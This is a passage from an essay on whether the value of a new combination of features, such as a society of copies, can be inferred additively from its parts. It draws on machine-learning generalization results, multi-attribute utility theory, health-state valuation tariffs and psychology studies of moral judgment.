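Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *conjunction-wise additivity*. Their theorem covers any number of components. With three or more, conjunction-wise additivity is less restrictive than it sounds, because the model can still use the smaller combinations it has seen. Suppose a third feature, variety, is worth 2 alone, and people have judged enjoyment with friendship at 12, enjoyment with variety at 6 and friendship with variety at 8. If there is no interaction among all three, a society with all of them is worth 12 + 6 + 8 − 4 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 17. The more defensible version of the first view needs this kind of calculation, in which known interactions carry over to a new whole and only the unseen combination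 adds no value of its own.

The theorem also shows that these models can't capture some relations between components. Suppose the two components are the identities of two friends, and what matters is whether they are the same person. The pairs (A, A) and (B, B) count as the same, and (A, B) and (B, A) do not. Giving each friend a number for each position and adding the numbers can't produce this result, because the first two pairs together contain the same components in the same positions as the last two. So a model of this kind couldn't learn from some pairs how being copies of each other affects the value of a friendship and then apply that to a new pair, unless someone supplied "same person" as a separate feature.

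### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

A model that can represent the exact pair will usually attribute some of the value to it, even when the true rule is additive. Many sets of weights fit the same judgments, and this kind of training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, which tends to divide the value among many weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the result a memorization leak.

In the worked example, the society with neither enjoyment nor friendship is worth 0, the one with only enjoyment is worth 4, and the one with only friendship is worth 3. Two societies have a similarity of 0 if they share no levels, 0.4 if they share one, and 1 if they share both. The kernel model fits all three values exactly, but part of each fitted value comes from the exact pair of levels. That part is −0.82 for the society with neither, 1.13 for the one with only enjoyment, and 0.93 for the one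 with only friendship. These pair contributions don't transfer to the society with both, so the model values it at 4.12 instead of 7. If sharing one level gave a similarity of 0.5, sharing the exact pair would contribute nothing extra, and the model would predict 7.

For one family of addition problems, Lippl and Stachenfeld derive a formula for the leak. Each component stands for a number, and the right answer is the sum of the two. The model trains on every pair in which at least one component comes from a chosen set of p numbers, and the numbers average zero both in that set and overall. On new pairs, it predicts the true sum multiplied by

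m = ps / (1 + (p − 2)s)

where s is the share of similarity that comes from one component. When s is 0.5, m is 1 and there is no leak. When s is 0.4 and p is 1, m is two thirds, and with p at 3 it rises to 0.86. It makes no difference whether the new pairs lie inside or beyond the range of the training numbers.

A constant factor keeps the new options in the right order among themselves, but the model still gets familiar options exactly right, so it misjudges new options relative to old ones. If m is two thirds, the model scores a new pair worth 5 at 3.3 and would rank it below a familiar pair worth 4. It scores a new pair worth −6 at −4. In this setting, a system that relied on such a model would pass over good new options and underestimate how bad the bad ones are.

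Shortcut bias is a different failure that arises when the features that matter depend on the context. Suppose a summary is good if it is brief and a story is good if it is vivid, and the training texts include every combination except long, vivid ones. Two thirds of the summaries are then good, and two thirds of the stories are bad. A model can do fairly well by learning that summaries are good and stories are bad, and memorising the exceptions. It will then wrongly label a long, vivid summary good and a long, vivid story bad.

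Lippl and Stachenfeld tested kernel models on a task with this structure. The training data included all the pairs needed to get the new cases right, yet each model got either all of them right or all of them wrong. In the hardest version, success depended on how strongly the model's representation emphasised pairs relative to single components, which varies with details such as the network's depth. With more of the combinations in the training data, a much wider range of models succeeded.

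They then trained ordinary neural networks on images that combined two or more pictures of digits or objects. A conjunction-wise additive formula predicted the networks' responses well. On the addition task, the networks compressed their answers for new pairs, as the theory predicts, and more training combinations reduced the compression. Moving the digits closer together, which made the networks' internal representation more specific to the pair, generally increased the compression. On the context task, the networks did better than chance on the two easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest.

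Lippl and Stachenfeld acknowledge limits to these results. Their theory describes one way of learning, with a fixed representation, and they give an early example of another mechanism that might do better. The theory's predictions for deep networks are qualitative, and they did not test large language models. The networks also learned tasks that a conjunction-wise additive rule can solve. Even so, the results are a reason for caution when a trained system values a new combination at roughly the sum of its parts. Such systems produce additive answers because of how they learn, so the answer is not evidence that the value is additive.

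### Predicting an interaction nobody has observed

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) shows that, under strong assumptions, a method can predict an interaction from judgments of one feature at a time. The main application is drug combinations, since researchers often know how cells respond to each drug alone but have tested few of the possible pairs.

The method uses the whole spread of results, while most methods use only the average. Suppose that many people rate a society with neither enjoyment nor friendship, and that the median rating is 10, with a quarter of ratings below 5 and a quarter above 20. With enjoyment alone, the median is 20 and the quartiles are 10 and 40. With friendship alone, the median is 30 and the quartiles are 15 and 60. Enjoyment therefore multiplies the ratings by 2, and friendship multiplies them by 3. If each feature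 added a fixed amount instead, the spread would keep its width, and the quartiles for enjoyment alone would be 15 and 30. The natural prediction for both features together is a median of 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, while an additive rule gives 20 + 30 − 10 = 40.

Šola and colleagues generalise this idea. In their model, a result is the sum of a separate contribution from each attribute and one or more interaction terms of the form g(β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + h(ε)), where the x's are the levels of the attributes, the β's are weights, g is a curve and ε is random noise. Because the noise is inside the curve, it moves each result along the curve, and the spread of results shows the curve's shape even at points that no single attribute could reach. Once the curve and the weights are known, they can be used to work out what happens when several attributes are present at once.

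Their theorem requires a good deal:

- The same single source of noise must affect every interaction, and more noise must always push the total interaction in the same direction.
- Each interaction must involve at least two attributes, and no two interactions can involve the same set.
- The noise must enter different interactions in ways that grow at different rates.
- The curves must be smooth and of a particular kind, built from exponentials and not purely polynomial.

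The theorem doesn't cover the worked example, because the interaction there, cxy, corresponds to a polynomial curve, which the last condition excludes. The data must also include the full range of each attribute, so the method applies to new combinations of familiar levels but not to new levels.

The assumption about noise is especially hard to defend for judgments of value. In the example, the spread was wider for a society with enjoyment than for one without. That could be because enjoyment multiplies value or because people disagree more about enjoyment. Both explanations fit every rating of the societies with one feature, but the second gives no reason to expect an interaction.

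The drug results show how much depends on whether the assumptions hold. On one collection of cancer-drug tests, Šola and colleagues trained their method on 11,856 measurements of single drugs and tested it on 358,560 measurements of pairs. Its mean squared error was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for an additive neural network. On a second collection, with over a million single-drug measurements, the additive network did better, with an error of 0.73 compared with 0.82. These errors are in units of the training data's variance, so even the better method was typically off by almost as much as single-drug results varied. Šola and colleagues also acknowledge that their neural networks don't enforce all the theorem's conditions. The single-drug data alone did not show which method would do better on each collection.

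### Assuming less and learning less

Someone who doubts that value is additive could assume only that the interaction isn't too large. If it lies between −2 and 5, the society with both features is worth between 5 and 12, so it is better than the society with enjoyment alone, which is worth 4. If the interaction could be as low as −10, the range is −3 to 12, and a cautious person might keep the familiar society.

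*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a scoring system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial. The system adds up points for risk factors and flags arrestees who reach a threshold as a higher risk for violent crime. Because the rule is fixed, people with the same risk factors always get the same score, so the data don't directly show what would have happened if they had gotten a different one. Many models fit the data equally well but disagree about what that would have been.

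Ben-Michael and colleagues consider all the models that fit the data and satisfy a stated restriction, then look for the rule that does best in the worst case. If the harm assigned to a new violent crime is low enough, they can safely improve on the existing rule by classifying some arrestees as lower risk. If it is high, their method keeps the existing rule. The changes they can justify also depend on the restriction. The approach makes the assumption explicit and limits the damage if other details are wrong, but someone still has to defend the restriction, and for a society of copies nobody knows how large an interaction is plausible.

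### Levels and features that nobody has judged

All these results concern new combinations of levels that people have already judged. Suppose the table of societies gets a fifth column, for minds that live a million years. An additive rule needs one more number for that column, and none of the existing judgments restricts it. So a society of such minds could have any value, even if we know the exact value of everything else in the table.

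Experiments with image recognition show the same limit. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 models to identify attributes such as the shape, size and colour of an object. Accuracy mostly fell as test images shared fewer attributes with their closest match in the training data. Almost all the models were perfect on familiar combinations, but none generalised properly on any of the six datasets when test images had attribute values that were absent from training.

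With numerical attributes, a person can do better by assuming how value changes with the attribute, such as an equal gain for every extra year of life. But as with extreme enjoyment, additivity doesn't determine which assumption is right.

A feature that has never varied, such as whether the members are copies of one another, poses a worse problem, because any contribution it makes is part of the baseline and no theorem can separate the two.

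### What would test the assumption

No theorem here gives any evidence that value is additive, or that its interactions have the form a method assumes. Only judgments about combined cases can do this. The simplest test needs all four corners of a square:

v(1,1) − v(1,0) − v(0,1) + v(0,0)

If the rule is additive, this quantity is 0. In the worked example it is 12 − 4 − 3 + 0 = 5 when there is a surplus. The test needs many ratings because of random variation. If ratings of one option have a standard deviation of about 1 across people, the result from a single set of four ratings has a standard deviation of about 2, and reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 16 ratings of each option. With 5 attributes of 5 levels, covering every pair of attributes would take 160 separate checks, and interactions among three or more attributes could still go undetected.

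Which features the squares vary matters more than how many squares there are. If enjoyment and friendship contribute separately to value in every human society, that supports additivity for humans. But it is little evidence about whether copying changes the value of friendship, because none of those squares varies copying. A square that tests this compares different people who aren't friends, different people who are, copies who aren't friends, and copies who are. The last is the society whose value we wanted to compute, so we could run the test only if we already knew that value.

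People could test indirectly whether copying interacts with friendship. They could judge descriptions of copies who live short or long lives, or who do or don't enjoy themselves, and check whether copying interacts with length of life or enjoyment. If it interacts with neither, that is some reason to expect that it doesn't interact with friendship either. A follower of Moore could fairly reply that an interaction is most likely with friendship, since friendship may depend on two people being distinct.

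Ratings can also fail the test only because of the scale they are on. The medians of 10, 20, 30 and 60 violate the additive rule by 20, but their logarithms satisfy it exactly, and ratings don't show which scale is right. Reversals of preference avoid this problem because they survive any change of scale that keeps the ranking. If people prefer long lives among friends and short lives among strangers, with everything else the same, no additive rule fits their preferences on any scale. Theorems in decision analysis show that, under some further conditions, preferences without such reversals do fit an additive scale.

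## Whether human preferences are independent across attributes

Decision analysts have built a discipline around interviewing people to look for reversals of preference. Multi-attribute utility theory is about choosing between options that differ in several ways, such as flats that differ in size, price and location. Its standard textbook is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The theory states which patterns of preference allow the values of separate features to be added, rather than assuming they can be. Analysts can ask people whether their preferences fit those patterns.

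### Preference independence

Suppose a diner prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish. The diner's preference about wine depends on the main course, so wine is not preference-independent of the main course. The main course can still be preference-independent of wine. If the diner rates beef with red at 10, beef with white at 7, fish with white at 6 and fish with red at 2, they prefer beef whichever wine comes with it. An additive rule requires independence in both directions, so no additive rule can represent this diner's preferences.

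With three or more attributes, the trade-off between two of them can also depend on a third. Suppose the diner always prefers better wine and a lower bill, but would pay £8 extra for the better bottle with beef and only £2 extra with a salad. Preferences are *mutually* independent if preferences over every group of attributes stay the same whatever the levels of the rest. An analyst tests this by finding how much extra the diner would pay for the better bottle, then changing the main course and asking again.

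### From independence to an additive scale

Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that mutual independence is enough for an additive value function if at least three attributes matter and some technical conditions hold. One can then give each level of each attribute a number so that people prefer one option to another exactly when its numbers have a higher total. In 1968 W. M. Gorman showed that if overlapping groups of attributes are independent, other groups formed from them are too, so checking for independence takes much less interviewing. With five attributes, testing the four pairs that contain one chosen attribute is enough.

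The technical conditions are roughly that preferences change smoothly, that the levels of each attribute form an unbroken range, and that every combination of levels is possible. A society of copies fits the last two poorly. A person either is a copy or isn't, and a society can't contain a thousand different people if all its members are copies of one person. When levels or combinations are missing, people can pass every independence test and still have preferences that no additive scale fits.

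When there are only two attributes, independence does not guarantee an additive scale, so a further condition is needed. Suppose the value of a society is x + y + x²y, where x is its level of enjoyment and y its level of friendship. More of either is always better, so each is independent of the other. Societies with (x, y) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally good, since both are worth 1, and so are societies with (1, 3) and (2, 1), since both are worth 7. On any additive scale, these two ties imply that (0, 3) and (2, 0) are also equally good, but they are worth 3 and 2. The Thomsen condition requires that whenever two ties of this form hold, the third holds too.

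This condition is unnecessary when there is a third attribute, because changes in the other two can be measured against it. Suppose people also care about length of life, and each unit of it adds 1 to an option's value. Raising enjoyment from 1 to 2 is worth one unit of life when there is no friendship, and four units when friendship is at level 1. The trade-off between enjoyment and life therefore depends on friendship, so the test for pairs detects an interaction that could not be detected with only two attributes.

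The theorem guarantees only that the sums rank options correctly. Further assumptions about strength of preference are needed to conclude that a gap of 2 on the scale is twice as large an improvement as a gap of 1. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points to published applications that justify an additive function by mutual independence and never mention these assumptions.

### Choices under risk

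A value function ranks options that are certain. A utility function also ranks gambles, by their average utility, and additivity is a stricter condition for a utility function. For example, one coin toss could lead to a society with both enjoyment and friendship on heads and neither on tails, while another leads to enjoyment alone on heads and friendship alone on tails. Each feature has a 50 per cent chance in both gambles, so additive utility makes them equally good. If utility is 0 for neither feature, 4 for enjoyment alone, 3 for friendship alone and 7 for both, each gamble averages 3.5. If the society with both features has a utility of 12 instead, the first gamble averages 6 and the second still averages 3.5, so utility is not additive.

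In 1971 Keeney introduced a weaker condition, utility independence, in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*. The course notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* illustrate it with a ticket that has an even chance of being for the morning or the afternoon. Time of day is utility-independent of price if the traveller values this gamble the same way whatever the ticket costs.

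If every group of attributes is utility-independent of the rest, utility is either additive or has Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative form:

1 + ku = (1 + kw₁u₁)(1 + kw₂u₂) … (1 + kwₙuₙ)

Each uᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level of an attribute to 1 for the best. Each weight wᵢ is the utility of an option with that attribute at its best and all the others at their worst. The constant k measures the interaction between attributes. When the weights add up to 1, k is 0 and the rule is additive. When they add up to less than 1, k is positive, and good levels of different attributes enhance one another. When they add up to more than 1, k is negative, and a good level of one attribute partly substitutes for a good level of another.

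In the worked example, dividing by 12 gives weights of 1/3 for enjoyment and 1/4 for friendship, which leave 5/12 for the interaction. The formula then gives k = 5, since 1 + 5 = (1 + 5/3)(1 + 5/4).

The same k applies to every pair, so we can use one observed interaction to predict others. The surplus of 5 for enjoyment and friendship is 5/12 of the product of their separate values, 4 × 3. If long life alone is worth 2, its surplus with enjoyment should be 5/12 of 8, or about 3.3, and the two together should be worth about 9.3. This helps the view that new options are combinations of familiar goods, because it values an unseen pair without assuming that the interaction is zero. But the prediction extends to copying only if copying is utility-independent too.

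Weaker independence conditions require more complicated functions. As Torrance, Furlong and colleagues explain in *Multi-Attribute Preference Functions*, the type of independence determines whether an analyst needs an additive, a multiplicative or a multilinear function. A multilinear function can include a separate interaction for every group of attributes, so with eight attributes it has 255 constants.

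### Health states under the 1997 tariff

Health economists have collected more data on combined attributes than almost anyone, because health services have to compare treatments for very different illnesses. In their usual method, the time trade-off, people state how many years in full health they would accept in place of ten years in some worse state. Someone who would accept six gives the state a value of 0.6. Full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states worse than death are negative.

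The EQ-5D questionnaire describes health by five attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the original version each has three levels, which makes 243 possible states. State 11223 means no problems with mobility or self-care, some problems with usual activities, moderate pain and extreme anxiety or depression. Nobody could ask people about all 243 states, so Dolan, Gudex and colleagues (1995), in *A social tariff for EuroQol*, interpolated from direct valuations of 45. The version published in 1997, *Modelling valuations for health states*, used 42. It became the standard UK tariff, and this is how it values state 11223:

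| Reason for the deduction | Amount |
|---|---|
| Any problem at all | 0.081 |
| Some problems with usual activities | 0.036 |
| Moderate pain or discomfort | 0.123 |
| Extreme anxiety or depression | 0.236 |
| At least one extreme problem | 0.269 |

The deductions add up to 0.745, so the state is worth 0.255. Without the last term it would be worth 0.524. (An additive model fitted from scratch would have different weights, so 0.524 isn't its prediction.)

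The tariff applies the last deduction only once, however many extreme problems there are. Extreme pain alone has a value of 0.264 and extreme anxiety alone has a value of 0.414. Together they have a value of 0.028, whereas adding the separate losses would give −0.322. The second extreme problem therefore lowers the value much less than it would alone.

This term can also reverse the ranking of two health states. A person whose only problem is an extreme one with usual activities has a value of 0.556, which is lower than the 0.623 for a person with moderate problems with mobility, self-care and pain. If both people also have extreme anxiety, the first value falls to 0.320 and the second to 0.118, so the first state is now better. No additive scale can fit both rankings.

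The reversal comes from the formula, though, and few people may have considered these four states. A single jump at the worst level is a crude description of preferences. *Modelling valuations for EQ-5D health states* refitted the same answers, from 2,997 people, using differences from the worst state. The new model still needed a term beyond the five separate attributes, so the interaction is unlikely to be just an artifact of the first analysis.

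### What people say about combined problems

Averages of people's direct valuations are better evidence than a fitted formula. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* reports these averages for a sample of 1,145 people, with about 100 valuations for most health states. Some states combine problems that other respondents valued separately. The third column below is 1, the value of full health, minus the loss that people assigned to each problem by itself.

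| State | Problems | Value if the losses add | Value people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11133 | Extreme pain, extreme anxiety | 0.147 | 0.263 |
| 11222 | Moderate problems with activities, pain and anxiety | 0.541 | 0.766 |
| 12213 | Moderate problems with self-care and activities, extreme anxiety | 0.258 | 0.383 |
| 12231 | Moderate problems with self-care and activities, extreme pain | 0.255 | 0.557 |

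All four combinations are better than an additive rule implies. The standard errors of the gaps are between about 0.05 and 0.08, so chance could explain the gaps of 0.116 and 0.125 but is unlikely to explain those of 0.225 and 0.302.

Most of this discrepancy seems to arise because having any problem at all lowers the value by 0.11, and the additive calculation subtracts that amount again for every problem. Subtracting it only once brings all four predictions to within 0.1 of what people said. In Moore's terms, full health would be a whole with a surplus, which the first illness would destroy. The defender of familiar goods can easily accept such a simple interaction. But it could be found only by having people value some combinations, because the values of the single problems fit an additive rule perfectly.

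### The Health Utilities Index

The Health Utilities Index Mark 3, which researchers at McMaster University in Canada developed, uses the multiplicative form. It has eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, ambulation, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. With five or six levels each, they make 972,000 states. According to the SCIRE Project, a guide to outcome measures, the formula is

u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

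where each b is 1 when there is no problem with that attribute and less than 1 otherwise. Suppose two problems each have a b of 0.8. Either one alone gives a utility of 0.726, a loss of 0.274. Both together give 0.506, a loss of 0.494, when the separate losses add up to 0.548. Seen from the bottom, curing one of the two problems gains 0.220 and curing both gains 0.494, which is more than twice as much. So the health problems partly replace one another as losses, while the cures enhance one another as gains.

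This function implies that preferences are independent across attributes when health outcomes are certain. It ranks states by a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so an additive scale gives the same ranking of all 972,000 states. The interaction between attributes affects only preferences over gambles. The UK tariff implies preference reversals even when outcomes are certain. The two can't both be exactly right about the same people, but Britons and Canadians may have different preferences, and the two questionnaires may also differ.

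Feeny, Furlong and colleagues (2002) compared the function's predictions with directly measured utilities for 73 health states. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.88, which is good for a formula that covers nearly a million states. The result concerns familiar attributes and levels, though, and the utilities came from a general population in Hamilton, Ontario.

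### Adding an attribute that was missing

A radically novel option has features that earlier descriptions never mentioned. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2011) studied a similar situation in *The impact of adding an extra dimension to a preference-based measure*. They interviewed members of the public in South Yorkshire, half of whom valued asthma states described by five attributes: concern about asthma, breathlessness, reactions to weather and pollution, sleep, and limits on activities. The other half valued states described by these five attributes plus pain or discomfort. The analysis used 1,455 valuations from about 180 people.

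If attributes contribute separately to value, mentioning pain should not change the weights on the others. When pain was added to the description, the loss from being totally limited in activities fell from 0.307 to 0.150, and the loss from constant breathlessness fell from 0.167 to 0.047. Both changes were significant at the 1 per cent level, while the weights for concern and sleep barely changed. One state had an average value of 0.64 when its description omitted pain and 0.78 when it included the words "no pain or discomfort". Using the longer description raised the average value for 2,791 asthma patients in a trial from 0.733 to 0.833.

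The experiment doesn't show that pain changes how bad breathlessness is. People who read the short description may have imagined some pain, especially in someone who can't do anything. The weight of 0.307 would then include part of the weight of pain, because the two go together in ordinary life, and the longer description separated them. Brazier and colleagues also suggest that people exaggerate whatever a description mentions, or simply count the attributes that have no problems. Their sample was too small to fit anything but additive models, and an extra term like the one in the UK tariff was not significant.

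All these explanations are a problem for valuing novel options through their familiar features. Additive models fitted each version of the questionnaire well, with average errors of 0.038 and 0.030, so the good fit with five attributes was no evidence that the weights would hold when a sixth was added, and two of them fell by half or more. Similarly, a person who has learned the value of friendship from descriptions that never mention copies might value it differently once copies are included.

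*Does context matter?* found much less interaction. It asked people in Australia, the UK and Ireland to choose between health states, sometimes telling them that the patient was in palliative care, and this context had little systematic effect on the weights. In Ireland it shifted the coefficient for one level of mobility by 0.237 in one version of the survey, and the coefficient for the next level by −0.262 in another. Opposite shifts in a few of many coefficients look more like chance than an interaction. So some additions barely change the old weights, and pain, which has a large weight of its own, may be unusually disruptive.

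### Why newer studies have not settled it

The newer EQ-5D-5L has five levels for each attribute and 3,125 states. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* (Feng, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) used answers from 996 people in England to compare models with and without interactions. The project's value set, described in *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017), has 20 parameters, one for each level worse than the best on each attribute, and no interactions. This is some evidence that interactions add little, but reviewers later found the time trade-off data to be of poor quality and advised against using the value set.

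Its replacement is *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), by Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues. They conducted 1,200 interviews, met their standards for data quality and collected values for 102 states. But with five attributes at five levels each, a rule that lets every pair of attributes interact has 181 numbers, as counted earlier, and 102 averages are too few to determine them. Such studies can detect a simple interaction, such as a penalty for any severe problem, but can't search for every possible one.

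The same obstacle affects the SF-6D, another health questionnaire. *A Spanish value set for the SF-6D based on the SF-12 v1* explains that 49 health states are enough to estimate an additive model, and that the survey added 29 more to look for interactions. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based* warns that so many interactions are possible that significant ones may be due to chance. In *Estimating a preference-based index for a menopause specific health quality of life*, terms for having any attribute at its worst or best level were significant in some models but did not significantly improve them. *International comparison of experience-based health state values at the population level* describes earlier results on interaction terms as mixed.

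### The success of simple sums

In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the best reason not to worry about violations of independence. A *proper* linear model adds up predictors using the weights that best predict some outcome in a sample, while an *improper* one uses other weights, such as equal ones. Earlier research had shown that proper models predict better than the unaided judgment of experts. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* presents evidence that improper models do too, and describes how equal weights were used to choose a bullet for the Denver police.

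His best-known example, described by Harford (2026) in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, uses only two predictors: how often couples have sex and how often they argue. In one set of data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary of the general finding, which is that equal weights are likely to predict new cases about as well as the weights that were optimal in the original sample. Unlike equal weights, optimal weights partly fit chance patterns in that sample.

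Dawes's results show that a sum can be useful even when the true rule isn't a sum. Over a limited range, the two kinds of rule can be almost impossible to tell apart, so the results don't show that the true rule is a sum. Suppose value is really x times y, and that across the cases people have judged, x and y have varied evenly and independently between 1 and 2. The best additive rule is then 1.5x + 1.5y − 2.25, which has equal weights, explains 98 per cent of the variation and is never wrong by more than 0.25.

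Outside that range, an option with x = 4 and y = 4 is worth 16, and one with x = 10 and y = 0.5 is worth 5. The additive rule scores them at 9.75 and 13.5, so it ranks the worse option higher. A system that searched for the highest score would tend to choose options like the second, with a huge amount of one good and very little of the other.

A similar failure occurs with health states, without any invented rule. Suppose an analyst knew the UK tariff's value for each extreme problem alone, but not for any combination. Adding the five losses gives 2.994, so the analyst would value the state with all five problems at −1.994. The tariff's value is −0.594. Every level in that state is familiar, and only the combination is new to the analyst. *Time trade-off* makes the general point that a regression's assumptions matter more in extrapolation than in interpolation, and recommends that researchers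 report the worst state they showed to respondents.

Dawes's kind of evidence also depends on outcomes that researchers can check, such as which couples are unhappy or, in the studies Dawes builds on, how professors rated their graduate students. Researchers have no such outcome for checking the predicted value of a society of copies.

### Redefining the attributes

When an independence test fails, practitioners often change the attributes and keep the additive model. The diner's preferences become independent if the attributes are the quality of the food, the quality of the wine and how well they suit each other. The extra terms in the UK tariff serve the same purpose for health. Atomists about value do something similar when they redescribe malicious pleasure. Keeney's 1972 paper, *Utility Functions for Multiattributed Consequences*, includes a procedure for checking whether the assumptions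 hold, which analysts can also use to test the new attributes.

As with desert in Oddie's example, people judge combinations first and use those judgments to find the right attribute. A fair test of the new list is therefore whether it predicts people's judgments of combinations that weren't used to choose it.

The remedy also assumes that someone can tell what level of the new attribute a novel option has. "How well the friends suit each other" may be a sensible attribute for human friendships, but applying it to copies requires first deciding whether being identical makes two friends a perfect match or no match at all, which was the original question.

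A better version of the asthma experiment could test how well old weights carry over to novel options. One group would value societies described only by enjoyment, friendship and length of life. A second group would value the same societies but also be told that all the members are different people, and a third would be told that they are all copies of one person. If the first two groups gave different weights to friendship, some people reading the short description must not have assumed that the members were all different people. If the second and third groups gave different weights, copying and friendship would interact, at least in people's judgments of descriptions. Survey researchers could run this now, with each person valuing several societies so that differences between respondents aren't mistaken for interactions. A null result would need large samples to be convincing, since in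 the Canadian data even 100 valuations per state left errors of 0.05 to 0.08 in each comparison.

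## Whether moral verdicts on combined cases follow from verdicts on their components

Psychologists have also looked for a rule that predicts people's moral verdict on a whole case from their verdicts on its parts. In their experiments, participants judge one wrong and then two wrongs together, or a bad attitude and a harmful result separately and then in the same story.

### Telling adding from averaging

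The psychologist Norman Anderson developed information integration theory, a method for finding such rules. It assumes that people give each piece of information a value and then combine the values into one response. To find the combining rule, a researcher writes a description for every combination of levels (a factorial design) and plots people's ratings of the descriptions.

Hommers and Anderson's *Moral Algebra of Harm and Recompense* applied the method to a story about stamp collectors. Students imagined that another collector had ruined some of their stamps, and rated on a 20-point scale how much punishment the offender deserved. The 18 versions of the story varied how the offender had acted (by accident, carelessly or on purpose), how many stamps were ruined (2 or 10) and how many of those the offender had replaced (none, half or all). Ratings can fail an additivity test merely because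 of the scale, so the students first saw extreme examples that fixed its two ends.

Suppose that an accident is worth 2 points of punishment and a deliberate act 10, and that two ruined stamps are worth 4 and ten are worth 8. For the multiplying rule, suppose instead that ruining only two stamps halves the punishment. These invented values give the following punishments:

| Rule | Accident, 2 stamps | Accident, 10 stamps | Deliberate, 2 stamps | Deliberate, 10 stamps |
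|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Averaging | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Multiplying | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

If people add or average intention and damage, the extra eight stamps make the same difference to an accident as to a deliberate act, so the lines on a graph are parallel. If they multiply, the stamps matter more when the act is deliberate, and the lines spread apart. In the first experiment, with 20 students, the lines were almost exactly parallel.

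Parallel lines fit both adding and averaging, so the second experiment, with 10 students, included stories that left out some of the information. Under the adding rule, learning that two stamps were ruined raises the punishment for an accident from 2 to 6 and for a deliberate act from 10 to 14. Under the averaging rule, it raises the first from 2 to 3 but lowers the second from 10 to 7, because the damage is mild compared with the intention. The students' ratings moved in opposite directions in this way, which no adding rule allows.

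An averaging rule with fixed weights is additive, in the sense used so far, as long as every description mentions the same features. Averaging and adding diverge when a new feature is added, because the weights in an average must sum to one and each extra feature leaves less weight for the others. This may partly explain why some weights fell in the asthma survey when the description mentioned pain, although averaging alone would have lowered all of them.

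Averaging can also lower the rating of a whole when something good is added to it. If close friendship rates 10 and a pleasant climate rates 4, a judge who averages gives a society with both a 7, which is lower than the rating for friendship alone. Most people would call this a mistake, since a pleasant climate surely doesn't make a good society worse. So when a verdict on a whole differs from the sum of the verdicts on its parts, the whole may have an organic value, or the judge may have averaged where adding was appropriate.

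The effect of replacing the stamps did not fit the parallel pattern. The more the offender replaced, the less the damage affected the punishment, and in the first experiment the intention also mattered less. The lines fanned out as if people were multiplying, but the results from stories with missing information again favoured averaging, with full replacement getting more weight than none. Replacement also affected the punishment several times as much as the damage did, though Hommers and Anderson point out that the replacement was not worth more than the damage. Ross counted making up for a wrong among his prima facie duties, and these students agreed that it always counts in the offender's favour, though how much it counted depended on the rest of the story.

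Hommers and Anderson report that children as young as four use the same averaging rule for replacement, although the values they put into it change with age. This supports the assumption that the rule stays fixed while its inputs vary. But the rule may not be the same for every adult. Forsyth (1985), in *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, grouped people by their ethical outlook. In two highly idealistic groups, people gave less credit for following a moral norm when the consequence was extremely bad.

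### When the worse deed counts for more

In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) tested the averaging rule on pairs of wrongs. First, 81 students rated 16 acts one at a time. On a scale where 1 is the worst, poisoning a neighbour's barking dog averaged 1.95, pocketing a tip left for a waitress 4.85, and keeping a dime found in a telephone booth 8.79. Another 100 students then rated 25 pairs of acts, and 38 more rated 64 pairs.

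The averaging rule's predictions had correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 with the average ratings in the two experiments. But the lines on the graph were not parallel, because the first act in a pair affected the verdict more when the second was mild than when it was serious. The individual ratings of 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern, which resembles the interaction between extreme problems in the UK health tariff.

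Birnbaum checked whether the rating scale had caused the interaction, for example because people had run out of room at the "seriously wrong" end. He removed the pairs containing either of the two worst acts, changed the labels on the scale, and rescaled the responses mathematically. The interaction remained each time. He proposed that people start from the average and shift towards the worse act by an amount that grows with the gap between the two acts. This rule cut the squared error by more than half.

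He suggested several reasons for the shift. People may give serious wrongs more weight because those acts call for a response, such as punishment. Or they may have a more precise idea of how bad a serious wrong is, so their verdict on the pair is closer to their verdict on that wrong. If the second explanation is right, people give most weight to the features they can judge most precisely. They will then give little weight to a new option's feature that they can hardly judge at all, such as copying, however much it matters.

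In 1974, Dwight Riskey and Michael Birnbaum extended the result to people who had done both good and bad things. They found that the worst deed dominates the verdict and that good deeds compensate only partly, according to the summary in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). On an additive rule, enough small kindnesses can make up for any wrong. If the 1974 result holds more widely, someone who added up a new society's good features could badly overrate it if it also had one terrible feature.

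A rule can have a correlation of 0.95 with moral verdicts and still be wrong. Suppose that five wrongs have a badness of 1 to 5, and that a judge rates every possible pair by its worse member alone. Across the 25 pairs, the sum of the two badness values still has a correlation of 0.86 with the judge's verdicts. Any two rules will broadly agree if, under both, making a part worse never makes the whole better.

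Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, used invented data to show that a wrong model can correlate better with the data than the right one. He recommended testing whether the deviations from a model follow a pattern, instead of measuring how well it fits overall. The same caution applies to Dawes's simple sums.

### Moral bookkeeping

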